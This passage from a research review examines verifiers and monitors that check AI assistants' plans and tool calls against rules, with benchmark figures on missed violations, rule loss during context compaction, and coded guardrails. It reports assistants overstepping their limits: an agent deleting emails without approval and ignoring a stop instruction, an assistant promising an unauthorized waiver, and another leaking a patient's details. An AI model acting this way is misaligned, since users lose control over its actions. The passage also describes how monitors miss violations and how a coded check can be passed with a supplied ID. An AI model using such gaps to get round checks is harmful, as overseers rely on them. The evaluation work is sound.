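These studies differ in too many ways to show whether violations written on purpose are more blatant. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Twelve models reviewed code for 42 hardware designs. Each design came in a correct version, a version with a bug that a language model had made while writing the code, and a version with a planted bug. The models missed 28 of 504 accidental bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected about a fifth of the correct designs in both cases. One likely reason they missed fewer planted bugs is that these often change a single visible symbol, such as a plus sign.

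Research on peer review suggests the same. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used a language model to insert contradictions into machine-learning papers. Their best system found over 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. On real papers that authors had withdrawn because of an error, it found between 16% and 26% of the errors, depending on how closely its criticism had to match the author's explanation. The gap overstates the effect of planting errors, because most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics and some of the explanations were vague. But planting did leave signs, since human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 planted errors did not fit with the sentences around them.

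The kind of violation the tester plants also matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), every system struggled to catch omissions, the kind of error the Venice plan makes by leaving out the flotation devices. Ghafouri's judges, which saw each step the assistant took, flagged 95% of the runs with a missing laboratory check. However, they also flagged at least a fifth of the correct versions of those runs, so some of this success came from a tendency to flag runs whether or not they contained an error. They caught 99% of the unit errors but only 49% of the cases where the assistant misreported a value from the patient's record. Her overall detection rate of 84% therefore depends partly on how many errors of each type she planted.

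A detection rate for planted violations is best treated as an optimistic estimate. Planting still works well for comparing two verifiers, or for testing a verifier on violations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. A sample of natural violations can show how far off the estimate is.

### The chance that an approved plan is broken

The parents in Venice have a plan marked "valid" and want to know how likely it is to violate a rule. To work that out, they need to know how often the planner makes mistakes and what share of good plans the verifier passes, as well as the verifier's detection rate.

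Let p be the share of plans that break at least one rule, r the share of those that the verifier rejects, and s the share of clean plans that it passes. Suppose p = 0.3, r = 0.8 and s = 0.95. Of 1,000 plans, 300 are broken, and the verifier passes 60 of them. It also passes 665 of the 700 clean plans. It therefore approves 725 plans, and 60 of those are broken, which is 8.3%. In general, the chance that an approved plan is broken is:

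`p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s]`

The quality of the planner has a large effect on the result:

| Share of plans that are broken | Share of approved plans that are broken |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 24.0% |

A value of 30% for p is plausible. If a planner has an independent 90% chance of obeying each of three rules, 27% of its plans will break at least one.

False alarms also raise the share of approved plans that are broken. If the verifier passed only half of the clean plans instead of 95%, it would approve fewer good plans but just as many bad ones, and 14.6% of approved plans would be broken. At the rates Jain and colleagues found (r = 0.25, s = 0.96), 25% of approved plans would be broken, only slightly below the 30% chance the parents started with.

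The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common errors are. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the warnings from her strongest judge would point to real errors if 1% of runs contained one, rising to 63% if 5% did.

In daily use, nobody labels the plans, so the company doesn't know p. But it does know what share of plans the verifier approves. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain why it can't treat that share as the share of good plans. In the example, the verifier approves 72.5% of plans although only 70% are clean, because its misses slightly outnumber its false alarms. If 10% of plans were broken, it would approve 87.5% although 90% were clean. They recommend a correction that dates from 1978. If a is the share of plans approved, then in the symbols used here:

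`p = (s − a) / (r + s − 1)`

With a = 0.725, this gives 0.225 / 0.75 = 0.3, as it should. The correction works even if the planner has become better or worse since the test, as long as r and s have stayed the same. But they may have changed, because a better planner could make subtler mistakes. The correction is also unreliable when r + s is close to 1, because it divides by a number close to zero. A verifier with r + s = 1 approves broken and clean plans equally often, so users learn nothing from its approval.

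All three quantities refer to whole plans, so r is usually higher than the detection rate for individual rules. The formula also applies only to the plan as it first reaches the verifier, so a plan that the user revises after a warning needs a separate calculation.

### How many violations a test needs

Suppose a verifier catches all 100 violations in a test. Its true miss rate, m, could still be above zero. If m were 3%, the chance of seeing no misses in 100 independent violations would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of m that makes this chance exactly 5%:

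`(1 − m)^100 = 0.05`, so `m ≈ 2.95%`

If a verifier misses no violations in a test, its highest plausible miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of violations tested. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% of violations therefore takes about 300 violations with no misses, and showing that it misses fewer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000. Adding plans that obey the rules doesn't help, because they provide no information about misses. MCJudgeBench has 653 constraints but only 65 clear violations, so a judge that caught all 65 could still have a miss rate of 4.5%.

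When a verifier misses some violations, the range of plausible detection rates is wider. The judge in *PROBE* caught 38 of 42 violations, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 78% to 96%. Rates for individual types of violation are often based on even fewer cases, such as the 18 dose errors in Ghafouri.

These calculations assume that the violations are independent. A hundred violations from ten similar holiday plans give much less information than a hundred from different plans, because misses can cluster in one plan. Similarly, the 504 verdicts on real bugs in *RTLReviewBench* come from twelve models reading the same 42 designs. Ghafouri accounts for this by calculating her ranges from repeated random samples of whole tasks, which keeps related runs together.

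Estimating the share of broken plans in daily use also takes a fair number of human labels. In one of Lee, Zeng and colleagues' examples, the judge correctly classifies 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, they needed about 200 human-labelled cases to narrow the 95% confidence interval for the corrected share to less than ten percentage points. Their method reduces the labelling somewhat by starting with a small batch, then focusing on whichever kind of case, right or wrong, adds more to the uncertainty.

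### What a report on a verifier should contain

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing a judge's error rates on both right and wrong answers, with confidence intervals and a statement of which sources of randomness they cover. A user deciding whether to rely on a plan verifier needs those figures and several others:

- The number of broken and obeyed rules in the test, and the number of plans they came from.
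- Who or what wrote the plans, and how many of the violations were planted.
- The source of the correct answers, with the rate of agreement between people on the broken rules in particular.
- The detection rate for hard rules, as a count and a range. Partly met rules should count as broken.
- The false alarm rate, also as a count and a range.
- The detection rate for each type of violation, such as missing steps, wrong order and exceeded totals.
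- The share of broken plans rejected and of clean plans passed, since users approve or reject whole plans.
- How often the verdict changes when the verifier checks the same plan again.
- If the report gives an accuracy figure, the accuracy of a verifier that approves everything.
- The chance that an approved plan is broken, for a stated share of broken plans, so that users with a better or worse planner can recalculate it.

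## Checking an assistant's actions against standing policies

The Venice parents check one plan before the day begins, but many assistants act for hours or weeks under rules that stay in force the whole time. An airline's customer-service assistant, for example, follows the same cancellation policy in every conversation. The policy is still a list of hard rules, but the steps are now actions the assistant takes one after another, some of them irreversible.

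### What the verifier has to read

The verifier needs the policy, the assistant's tool calls and the tools' results. The results matter because the same call can break one rule but comply with a similar one. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that attempts a forbidden operation and fails, which breaks a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it.

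Some rules apply only after an earlier event. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) describe a policy under which the assistant must connect a customer to a human agent once the customer has said "representative" four times, but not before. A verifier that reads only the latest message can't tell whether it contains the third mention or the fourth. Other rules require a later action. One policy in the tests of Soteria, which verifies plans for tool-using assistants, requires the assistant to read a file back after writing it. Writing the file doesn't break the rule, and a violation becomes certain only if the session ends before the assistant reads the file back.

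The verifier may also need to know where information came from. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical practice's office assistant that keeps notes from earlier emails. When one diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves notes about another patient and copies details from them into its reply. The reply could pass for ordinary advice, so the verifier would need to see the retrieved notes to tell whose details they are.

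### How well language models detect violations

Wen and colleagues built PolicyGuardBench, a set of about 60,000 pairs, each containing one recorded browser session and one rule. The 733 sessions come from an assistant that used shopping sites, maps and other web services. GPT-4o proposed rules such as "Do not submit a form without filling mandatory fields", and people filtered them down to 2,195. People first labelled some examples by whether the session broke the rule, and a language model then labelled most of the pairs. When people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with 89.8% of the labels. Wen and colleagues also trained a small model, PolicyGuard-4B, to detect violations. It reads the rule and a list of actions, such as "Click link 'My Account'", and answers "violation" or "no violation".

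DynaGuard is a family of small models that check a conversation against a whole policy and decide whether the assistant broke any of its rules. Its test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, with a median of ten rules per policy and a maximum of 91. To label the training conversations, Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each rule separately, which they consider easier for a general-purpose model than judging the whole policy at once. The largest DynaGuard model has an F1 score of 73.1% on DynaBench, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for LlamaGuard 3, which was built to detect fixed categories of harmful content.

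F1 doesn't separate misses from false alarms. Feng and colleagues published separate figures for DynaGuard when they compared it with their own model, AdaGuard. They also tested DynaGuard on AdaptiveSafety, their set of 1,000 cases focused on assistants that use tools.

The study of assistants with memory used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, giving it an incoming email, the notes the assistant had retrieved and the assistant's draft reply. Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 855 pairs of replies. Each pair contained two replies to the same email, one written with memory and one without. The table gives the results for the replies written with memory.

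| Verifier | Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | PolicyGuardBench | about 82% | about 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | PolicyGuardBench | about 79% | about 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PolicyGuardBench | about 89% | about 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | PolicyGuardBench | about 86% | about 12% |
| DynaGuard-8B | DynaBench | 69% | about 9% |
| DynaGuard-8B | AdaptiveSafety | 73% | about 45% |
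| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | email replies, confidentiality | 98% (1 of 62 missed) | 12% (95 of 793) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | email replies, authorization | 86% (9 of 64 missed) | 3% (26 of 791) |

The PolicyGuardBench rates are calculated from published accuracy and F1 scores, assuming violations are as common in the test set as in the whole benchmark (42.4%). DynaGuard's false alarm rates are calculated from its precision and recall.

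Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same accuracy on PolicyGuardBench, 89.8% and 90.5%, but Claude missed about twice as many violations. Of 1,091 PolicyGuard-4B errors analyzed, 90.3% were also missed violations rather than false alarms. Common problems included conditional rules about scrolling and sessions that lacked a required final confirmation. Its error rate was only modestly higher on sessions of more than nine steps (10.0%) than on shorter ones (8.4%). All the general-purpose models in the table are old, and current ones may do better.

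DynaGuard's false alarm rate rose from about 9% on its own benchmark, DynaBench, to about 45% on AdaptiveSafety. AdaGuard's 4B version was 89.3% accurate on AdaptiveSafety but only 71.8% accurate on DynaBench, where DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1%. Each model did best on the test that most resembled its training data, so a company should test either model on its own policy before relying on it.

The email judge missed one confidentiality violation, but only 61 of its 156 confidentiality warnings were right. Al-Tawaha and colleagues sorted the judge's 159 disagreements with the human labels across the whole study. In 78 cases, the judge flagged normal office work. In 31, it cited information that wasn't in the reply. For example, it flagged the assistant for revealing details about a patient named Thomas Davis, whom the reply never mentioned. In another 26, it treated people's own data as somebody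 else's. A researcher can correct for these errors, but in a live system they would block a student from receiving his own grades.

The judge's missed authorization violations are more worrying because the assistant may already have made a promise to the user. In one case, an assistant at a university registrar's office told a student it had approved a waiver, which it had no authority to do. It made the same promise with and without memory, but the judge flagged only the reply written with memory.

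### Stopping an action before it happens

A verifier can prevent harm only if it checks an action before the assistant carries it out. Wen and colleagues therefore tested whether models could judge a session from its first few steps. PolicyGuard-4B was 91.0% accurate after one step and 81.9% after five, and most other models showed a similar decline. Wen and colleagues suggest that the first action often reveals what the assistant is trying to do, while later harmless steps obscure it.

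A simpler explanation for the high early accuracy is that violations are rare among the one-step cases. Llama 3.2 3B detected only about 18% of violations in complete sessions, yet it scored 90.9% after one step. A model that nearly always answers "no violation" can score that well only if violations are rare. The early accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can predict violations.

In a live simulation, PolicyGuard-4B checked each proposed action, blocked those it judged to be violations and made the assistant try again. It blocked 72% of the proposed actions that broke a rule. The share of tasks that the assistant completed without a violation rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. That is a useful gain, but the sample may have been as small as 49 tasks, with the number completed without a violation rising from 5 to 8.

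### Rules that vanish from a long session

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session outgrows this window, the software usually has the model summarise the work so far, deletes the original text and continues from the summary. In this process, called compaction, the assistant loses any rule that the summary leaves out.

TechCrunch reported a likely case in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest emails to delete or archive and to wait for her approval before doing anything. It started deleting emails without her approval. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on until she reached the computer it was running on. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Yue believed that her real inbox was large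 enough to trigger compaction, and that the summary had left out the instruction. This is her own diagnosis, and assistants also sometimes break rules that are still in their context.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often summaries drop rules. In one of their tests, an assistant had to rebuild a command-line program from scratch. The opening message gave three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary prompt asked for "constraints, or preferences that should persist". Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each summary still stated each rule, and its verdicts closely matched those of a person who labelled 110 summaries.

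On average, the first summary had lost 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth had lost 1.93. Once a summary drops a rule, later summaries have nothing to copy it from. The models also differed greatly:

| Model | Average rules missing, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

A single model probably loses rules more slowly than the overall rise suggests. The two GPT models drop more rules than Claude from the start, and they account for more of the late summaries because they compacted far more often at the lower thresholds.

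Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding-assistant sessions, using a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the constraints that described what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An assistant can often recover a description of the product from its files, but an instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything" may exist only in the conversation. They cite an earlier test, COMPINT, in which such instructions survived compaction only about 17% of the time. That test mostly used open-weight models with smaller context windows.

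The 19% loss rate depends on the judge. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave a rate of 24.5%. The two agreed on 239 of the 269 constraints (88.8%), but they would have agreed on about two thirds by chance, and kappa was 0.681. They agreed less about which constraints were lost, as both judges marked only 43 of the 73 constraints that at least one marked as lost.

### Do violations rise when a rule disappears?

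Salle and colleagues checked whether assistants broke a rule more often after a summary had dropped it. For the program-building test, they excluded sessions with a violation before the first summary and counted each rule after each summary as a separate case. For the real sessions, they counted only constraints that became relevant again.

| Test | Broken after the summary dropped the rule | Broken after the summary kept it |
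|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a program | 23 of 3,940 (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) |
| Real coding sessions | 7 of 24 (29%) | 26 of 137 (19%) |

Both comparisons point towards more violations, but either difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28). Differences between models could also explain part of the result. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of the rules, and in 10 of its 12 sessions with a violation, it broke a rule before any compaction. A missing rule also often does no immediate harm, since half of the constraints dropped from the real sessions never came up again.

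A verifier that reads the same summary as the assistant can't report a breach of a rule that the summary omits, except by luck. The summary may also leave out earlier events that determine whether a rule applies. The safest arrangement is to give the verifier its own copy of the policy and a complete log of tool calls, and never to summarise either. This is easy when a company has a written policy, but harder when a user adds a rule mid-session, because the system first has to recognise it as a rule and store it.

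### Putting the rule in code

A rule written into a tool's code still applies if a summary leaves it out. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. The code wraps a tool and rejects any call that breaks a rule. For example, the code can check that a ticket belongs to the customer making the request before the cancellation tool runs. It can also block every other tool until the customer has logged in, or show a fixed confirmation message instead of relying on the assistant to ask for confirmation.

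Soteria goes further by checking the whole plan in advance. The earlier airline example shows how. Its rule is that the assistant must check for flown flights before it cancels a reservation, which Soteria expresses as a condition on the log of tool calls:

`For every Cancel(r), there is an earlier NoFlown(r) that returned true.`

Here `r` is the reservation number, and `NoFlown` is a tool that returns true if the passenger has taken none of the flights. In effect, a true result from `NoFlown(r)` becomes a precondition of `Cancel(r)`.

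The plan that broke this rule, for reservation RES123, had three steps:

1. Look up RES123.
2. Calculate how many hours have passed since the booking.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, call `Cancel(RES123)`. Otherwise, refuse.

The verifier checks both branches. The branch that refuses contains no cancellation, so it complies with the rule. On the other branch, when the assistant reaches `Cancel(RES123)`, the log contains a lookup and a time calculation but no call to `NoFlown`. The verifier rejects the plan and reports the broken rule to the planner.

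The repaired plan must call `NoFlown(RES123)` before the cancellation, cancel only if the result is true, and refuse otherwise. Adding the call alone is not enough, because the verifier also checks the case where the tool returns false. The call must be for the reservation being cancelled, because the formula requires the same `r` in both calls.

The planner can retry up to eight times. If the plan still fails, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified version. In an airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria verified 65 of 68 plans within the retry limit. Much of this success came from a library of verified procedures, such as one for cancellations and another for refunds, that the planner could combine. Without the library, Soteria verified 38 of 60 plans.

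Verifying a plan also doesn't ensure that the assistant will follow it. Soteria therefore has a monitor that checks every tool call against the formulas and the log, and blocks any call that would break a rule. The assistant can then look at the plan to find a permitted next step.

### Coded checks and LLM verifiers on the same tasks

He and colleagues compared Soteria with NeMo Guardrails on the same 50 airline tasks. They set up NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit, so that a language model judged each proposed action. In the table, a task counts as successful if the assistant completed it without breaking any of the formal rules.

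| Assistant's model | Measure | No check | LLM verifier | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Tasks without a violation | 64% | 76% | 100% |
| | Successful tasks | 34% | 40% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks without a violation | 58% | 62% | 100% |
| | Successful tasks | 28% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tasks without a violation | 58% | 60% | 100% |
| | Successful tasks | 30% | 24% | 70% |
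| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tasks without a violation | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| | Successful tasks | 52% | 54% | 88% |

The LLM verifier helped GPT-5.4-mini but barely changed the violation rates of the other models. Soteria's 100% is less surprising because the monitor blocked violations of the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count them. The gain in successful tasks is more informative. Part of it comes from removing violations, but the assistants also completed more airline tasks when He and colleagues left violations out of the scoring. Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate on that measure rose from 64% to 88%.

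The monitor was responsible for most of the fall in violations. When He and colleagues added the parts of Soteria one at a time, verifying plans reduced violations from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini. Adding the library of procedures changed the counts to 12 and 22, and adding the monitor brought both to zero. However, a monitor that only blocks bad calls can't enforce rules that require a later step, such as reading a file back. For those rules, the system has to check that every route through the plan includes the step, and then check again at the end of the session.

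Soteria also has drawbacks. It makes a new plan each time the customer replies, which raised the cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini from about 3 cents to 12.5 cents. On 43 longer tasks involving files and documents, both Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without checks. Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate fell from 30.2% to 18.6%. But more than half of the tasks it completed without checks included a violation, so the share it completed without a violation rose from 11.6% to 18.6%.

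Hong and colleagues tested simpler coded checks. They gave each assistant the full policy in its instructions and recorded how often it broke a rule that code could have enforced, then repeated the tasks with the checks switched on.

| Tasks | Model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Success, no checks | Success, coded checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
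| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Without checks, 20% to 78% of tasks had a violation, depending on the condition. The highest rate was in medical tasks where a simulated user tried to manipulate the assistant, and the assistant had general-purpose web requests instead of specific tools. With specific tools, the rate for those users was 62%. The counts may be slightly high, because Hong and colleagues also recorded a violation when the assistant couldn't supply a detail that the check needed.

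Task success rose in every comparison, although the airline gains were small enough to be due to chance. When a call is blocked, the assistant receives an error that describes the problem, and it can often find a permitted way to finish the task. A sound verifier helped in the planning puzzles partly for the same reason. These results are good evidence that strict checks don't make assistants less useful, at least in services with a narrow set of tasks.

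### Rules that code cannot enforce

Hong and colleagues examined 126 policy requirements from the three settings and judged that code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. These were 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records. The medical policy is the least realistic of the three because language models wrote it. Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 needed only simple checks, such as comparing a customer's ID with the one on the ticket. The other five needed temporal logic or a way of tracking where information goes.

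The remaining rules were of four kinds:

- Rules about tone or manner, such as staying neutral in a medical conversation.
- Rules against making things up.
- Rules about following a procedure in conversation, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Rules that need common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

A designer can sometimes replace one of these rules with one that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that, but a customer who writes "I'd like some money back" would be refused. An LLM verifier is better suited to the original rule, though it will miss some violations and raise some false alarms.

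A rule may also be enforceable but have no code that enforces it. Hong and colleagues implemented 23 of the 34 medical rules they considered enforceable. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge the team didn't have, such as the correct units for each drug.

### Rules that are coded wrongly

When someone has coded a rule, the guarantee covers only the code, which may not match the original sentence. He and colleagues needed 24 to 41 formulas for each of their three sets of tasks, and writing and checking them took a few hours per set. They corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the first human review had let mistakes through. The 100% figure describes performance against the corrected formulas, but a company with a new policy would start with uncorrected ones.

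The cancellation rule shows how such a mistake could survive. The formula requires an earlier `NoFlown` result but sets no limit on how old it can be. Suppose the assistant checks RES123 in the morning, the passenger takes the first flight at noon, and the customer asks to cancel that evening in the same session. The morning's result still satisfies the formula, so the monitor would allow the cancellation. This gap would hardly matter in a five-minute conversation. But for an assistant that works all day, the formula should require a new check immediately before the cancellation, or the cancellation tool should look up the flight status itself.

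The code also depends on the facts it receives. In Hong and colleagues' airline test, the cancellation tool compares the ticket owner's ID with a user ID that the assistant supplies. If the assistant supplied the owner's ID while serving someone else, the check would pass and that person could cancel the ticket. Taking the ID directly from the login system would prevent this, because the language model would no longer supply it.

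## What users do when they find a missed violation

To find a missed violation, a user has to read the plan closely, which is the work the verifier was meant to save. The most direct evidence on how people react comes from the user studies of U-Define and VeriPlan. Each study had at most 12 participants, and most of the evidence on failed checks comes from interviews.

### U-Define with everyday users

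Lee and colleagues recruited 12 people through university mailing lists. Each person worked on the holiday, wedding or dinner-party scenario and tried four versions of the system in random order. The full version had hard rules and soft preferences, two each had only one of these, and the last had neither. After each version, the researchers interviewed participants and had them rate its usefulness, usability and output quality, as well as their satisfaction, on seven-point scales. They also counted how often participants went back to fix a constraint.

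The table shows how the other versions compared with the full one:

| Version | Perceived performance | Usefulness | Satisfaction | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft preferences only | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference | more (p = 0.018) |
| Hard rules only | no significant difference | lower (p = 0.007) | lower (p = 0.041) | fewer (p < 0.001) |
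| Neither | lower (p = 0.004) | lower (p < 0.001) | lower (p = 0.005) | more (p < 0.001) |

The full version clearly did better than a plain language model. But adding hard rules to the version with soft preferences didn't significantly raise any rating, so the ratings don't show that people were happier with formal checks. A study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate improvement.

Fewer corrections can be a good or a bad sign. Participants said they made fewer with the full version because they no longer had to check every requirement themselves. They made the fewest with hard rules alone, but partly because each check was slow and the rules felt rigid. Eight participants spent a long time on a first version of the plan and then changed little.

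### When the check failed

Six of the 12 participants reported greater frustration when the system didn't behave as they expected, either because it misread a rule or because the verifier missed violations in a plan that broke several hard rules. One participant said the system kept failing to check a single rule, and "that was a deal breaker for me". Another said that missing hard rules "will have big consequences".

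Lee and colleagues conclude that users found even one verification error unacceptable. The quotations don't quite support this, because the "deal breaker" was a rule that the system missed repeatedly. Six of the 12 participants were frustrated, but the study doesn't report how many noticed an error, so the six could be anywhere from half to all of those who did. Even if all 12 noticed one, the result is compatible with anywhere from 21% to 79% of similar users reacting this way. The study also doesn't separate frustration over misread rules from frustration over missed violations.

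Participants were more forgiving about soft preferences. They expected the system to overlook some, and one participant called a plan that missed a preference "fine". But when participants had only soft preferences, several found violations hard to spot and needed extra rounds to correct them.

One participant objected that a plan had received five stars even though it broke some hard rules, and asked whether the system knew this. The stars rated only soft preferences, so the verifier may not have made a mistake, but the participant reasonably took them to mean that the whole plan was good.

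Some participants responded to problems by making their rules stricter. Five turned a soft preference into a hard rule after a plan failed to satisfy it. This may get the preference enforced, but it also makes the user less forgiving the next time the system misses it.

Others tested the system. Nine participants were satisfied with how it handled hard rules, particularly after switching individual rules on and off. One planned a wedding with and without a rule requiring a formal portrait session, and found that the system checked for the session consistently only when the rule was on. This is a sensible test, but it doesn't show whether the verifier would catch a violation if the planner follows the rule each time. Checking a plan against a rule that it obviously breaks would be more informative.

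### Control and errors in VeriPlan

The VeriPlan study also had 12 participants, five of whom had little or no experience with language models. Each worked on two of three scenarios: escorting members of a quarrelling family through a hospital, cooking for a dinner party and scheduling a busy week. They compared the full system with three reduced versions. One had no strictness sliders, one didn't let participants check and correct the translated rules, and one was a plain language model with no verifier.

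The full system scored higher than the plain model on perceived performance (p = 0.001), usefulness (p = 0.026) and satisfaction (p = 0.010). It also scored higher than the version without corrections on all three scales (p = 0.001, 0.009 and 0.007). Removing only the sliders significantly lowered the usefulness rating (p = 0.047) but none of the others. Ease of use did not differ significantly.

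No version removed only the model checker, so these ratings can't isolate its effect, but they do suggest that a checker is of little use if people can't correct its rules. In the test Lee and colleagues used, a smaller p-value normally means a larger difference from the full system. On all three scales, the p-value was slightly smaller for the version with an uncorrectable checker than for the plain language model, which had no checker. Participants therefore seem to have rated the version with the uncorrectable checker no better than the plain model, although the researchers didn't compare the two directly.

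The interviews support this. One of the five participants who gave up on that version said they couldn't trust the output because they knew the rules were wrong. They said they would have to double-check every plan, so they might as well write their own. However, this participant lost trust because of a misread rule, not a missed violation.

Participants took errors more calmly when they could see and correct them. One suspected the model checker was assuming something, asked the system why and adjusted the rules. The participant said it "wasn't that big of a problem". Seven participants said the feedback on broken rules helped them work out what to change. With the language model alone, eight found it a burden to look for errors themselves.

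Six participants used VeriPlan's sliders to make rules stricter after the planner had overlooked them, but four didn't know what the percentages did. In the hospital scenario, one participant set the rule that nobody travels without an escort to 70% as a compromise. Someone who later found an unescorted patient in the plan might blame the verifier for missing a violation, when in fact the 70% setting allowed VeriPlan to skip the rule.

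### What the experts did

In sessions of about an hour each, the six professionals in the second U-Define study relied mostly on hard rules, such as regulations, budgets and deadlines, and often left the soft preferences blank. Because LTL couldn't express many of these rules, checks failed more often than for everyday users.

The experts also rated the system's performance lower, and Lee and colleagues think the failed checks probably contributed. The lower ratings could also have come from the experts' more demanding tasks, or from the system's lack of knowledge that the experts took for granted. For example, it allowed a week for installing a toilet, which normally takes a day. The experts used only the full version, so the study can't separate these causes.

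The six users generally didn't abandon the system. Five found it useful, and four simplified their tasks and rules because of missing background knowledge and limited time. All six wanted the system to assist them while they made the final decisions. That may make errors easier to tolerate, because a professional who plans to revise a draft anyway isn't relying on the verifier alone.

### Do missed violations erode trust?

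The two U-Define studies and the VeriPlan study can't show how much a missed violation changes trust. They measured usefulness, satisfaction and perceived performance, but none measured trust on a scale. The researchers also didn't control which participants saw a failed check, so those who complained about missed violations might have had harder plans or higher expectations from the start.

Controlled experiments on alarms and other automated aids provide better evidence. Researchers in this field distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance means acting on a warning, as when a parent adds flotation devices because the verifier reported them missing. Reliance means assuming that all is well when there is no warning, as when a parent accepts a plan because the verifier reported nothing. Missed violations give users a good reason to rely less on the verifier's silence, but no reason to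 ignore its warnings.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no help, and the other three each had an aid meant to announce every failure. The first aid was perfect, the second missed 32 of 40 failures, and the third caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms. Both faulty aids were right in 60% of the trials.

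| Aid | Average response to a failure | Response when the aid correctly announced it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Missed failures | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
| Raised false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

Students whose aid missed failures still responded quickly to its warnings. But they also watched the gauge themselves, which made their tracking somewhat worse, and caught 95% of the failures the aid missed. Those whose aid raised false alarms responded more slowly to real warnings, and their tracking was worse even when the aid gave no warning. The two groups' average response times differed by about 1.4 standard deviations, which is a large difference, but each group had only seven or eight people.

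Dixon and colleagues told the students in their experiment which kind of error to expect, a warning U-Define's users did not have. The screen also showed the students after every trial whether their answer had been right.

In a larger study, *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), 88 people performed a simulated flight task while responding to an automated signalling system. The system was right 90% or 60% of the time, and its errors were mostly misses for some participants and mostly false alarms for others. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance, as in the earlier experiment. False alarms reduced only compliance, whereas Dixon and colleagues found that they reduced both.

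Chancey and Handley also measured trust and tested whether it explained the changes in behaviour. False alarms lowered people's trust in the system, which led them to act on fewer warnings. For misses, the evidence favoured the conclusion that changes in trust did not explain the fall in reliance. People may have learned that the lack of a warning did not reliably mean that nothing was wrong, and so checked more often.

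Misses may still reduce trust. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) cites earlier research in which both misses and false alarms reduced trust. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) cites an experiment on automated route planning, a task closer to planning a holiday, in which a high error rate reduced trust. People could lose trust after a miss but check more mainly for other reasons.

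Trust ratings also predict behaviour imperfectly. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the correlation between how much people trusted an automated adviser and how often they followed its advice was 0.45, so trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports much higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95, between trust in an AI assistant and willingness to accept its help, but these were calculated from averages at each level of trust. Averaging removes most individual differences, which makes a correlation look stronger.

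*Adjust for Trust* also found that people with low trust more often rejected help they should have accepted. If the Venice parents stop trusting the verifier altogether after it misses the lunchtime dose, they might ignore its correct warning about the swim. They would do best to check medication rules by hand and keep acting on the verifier's warnings.

### Whether misses or false alarms annoy people more

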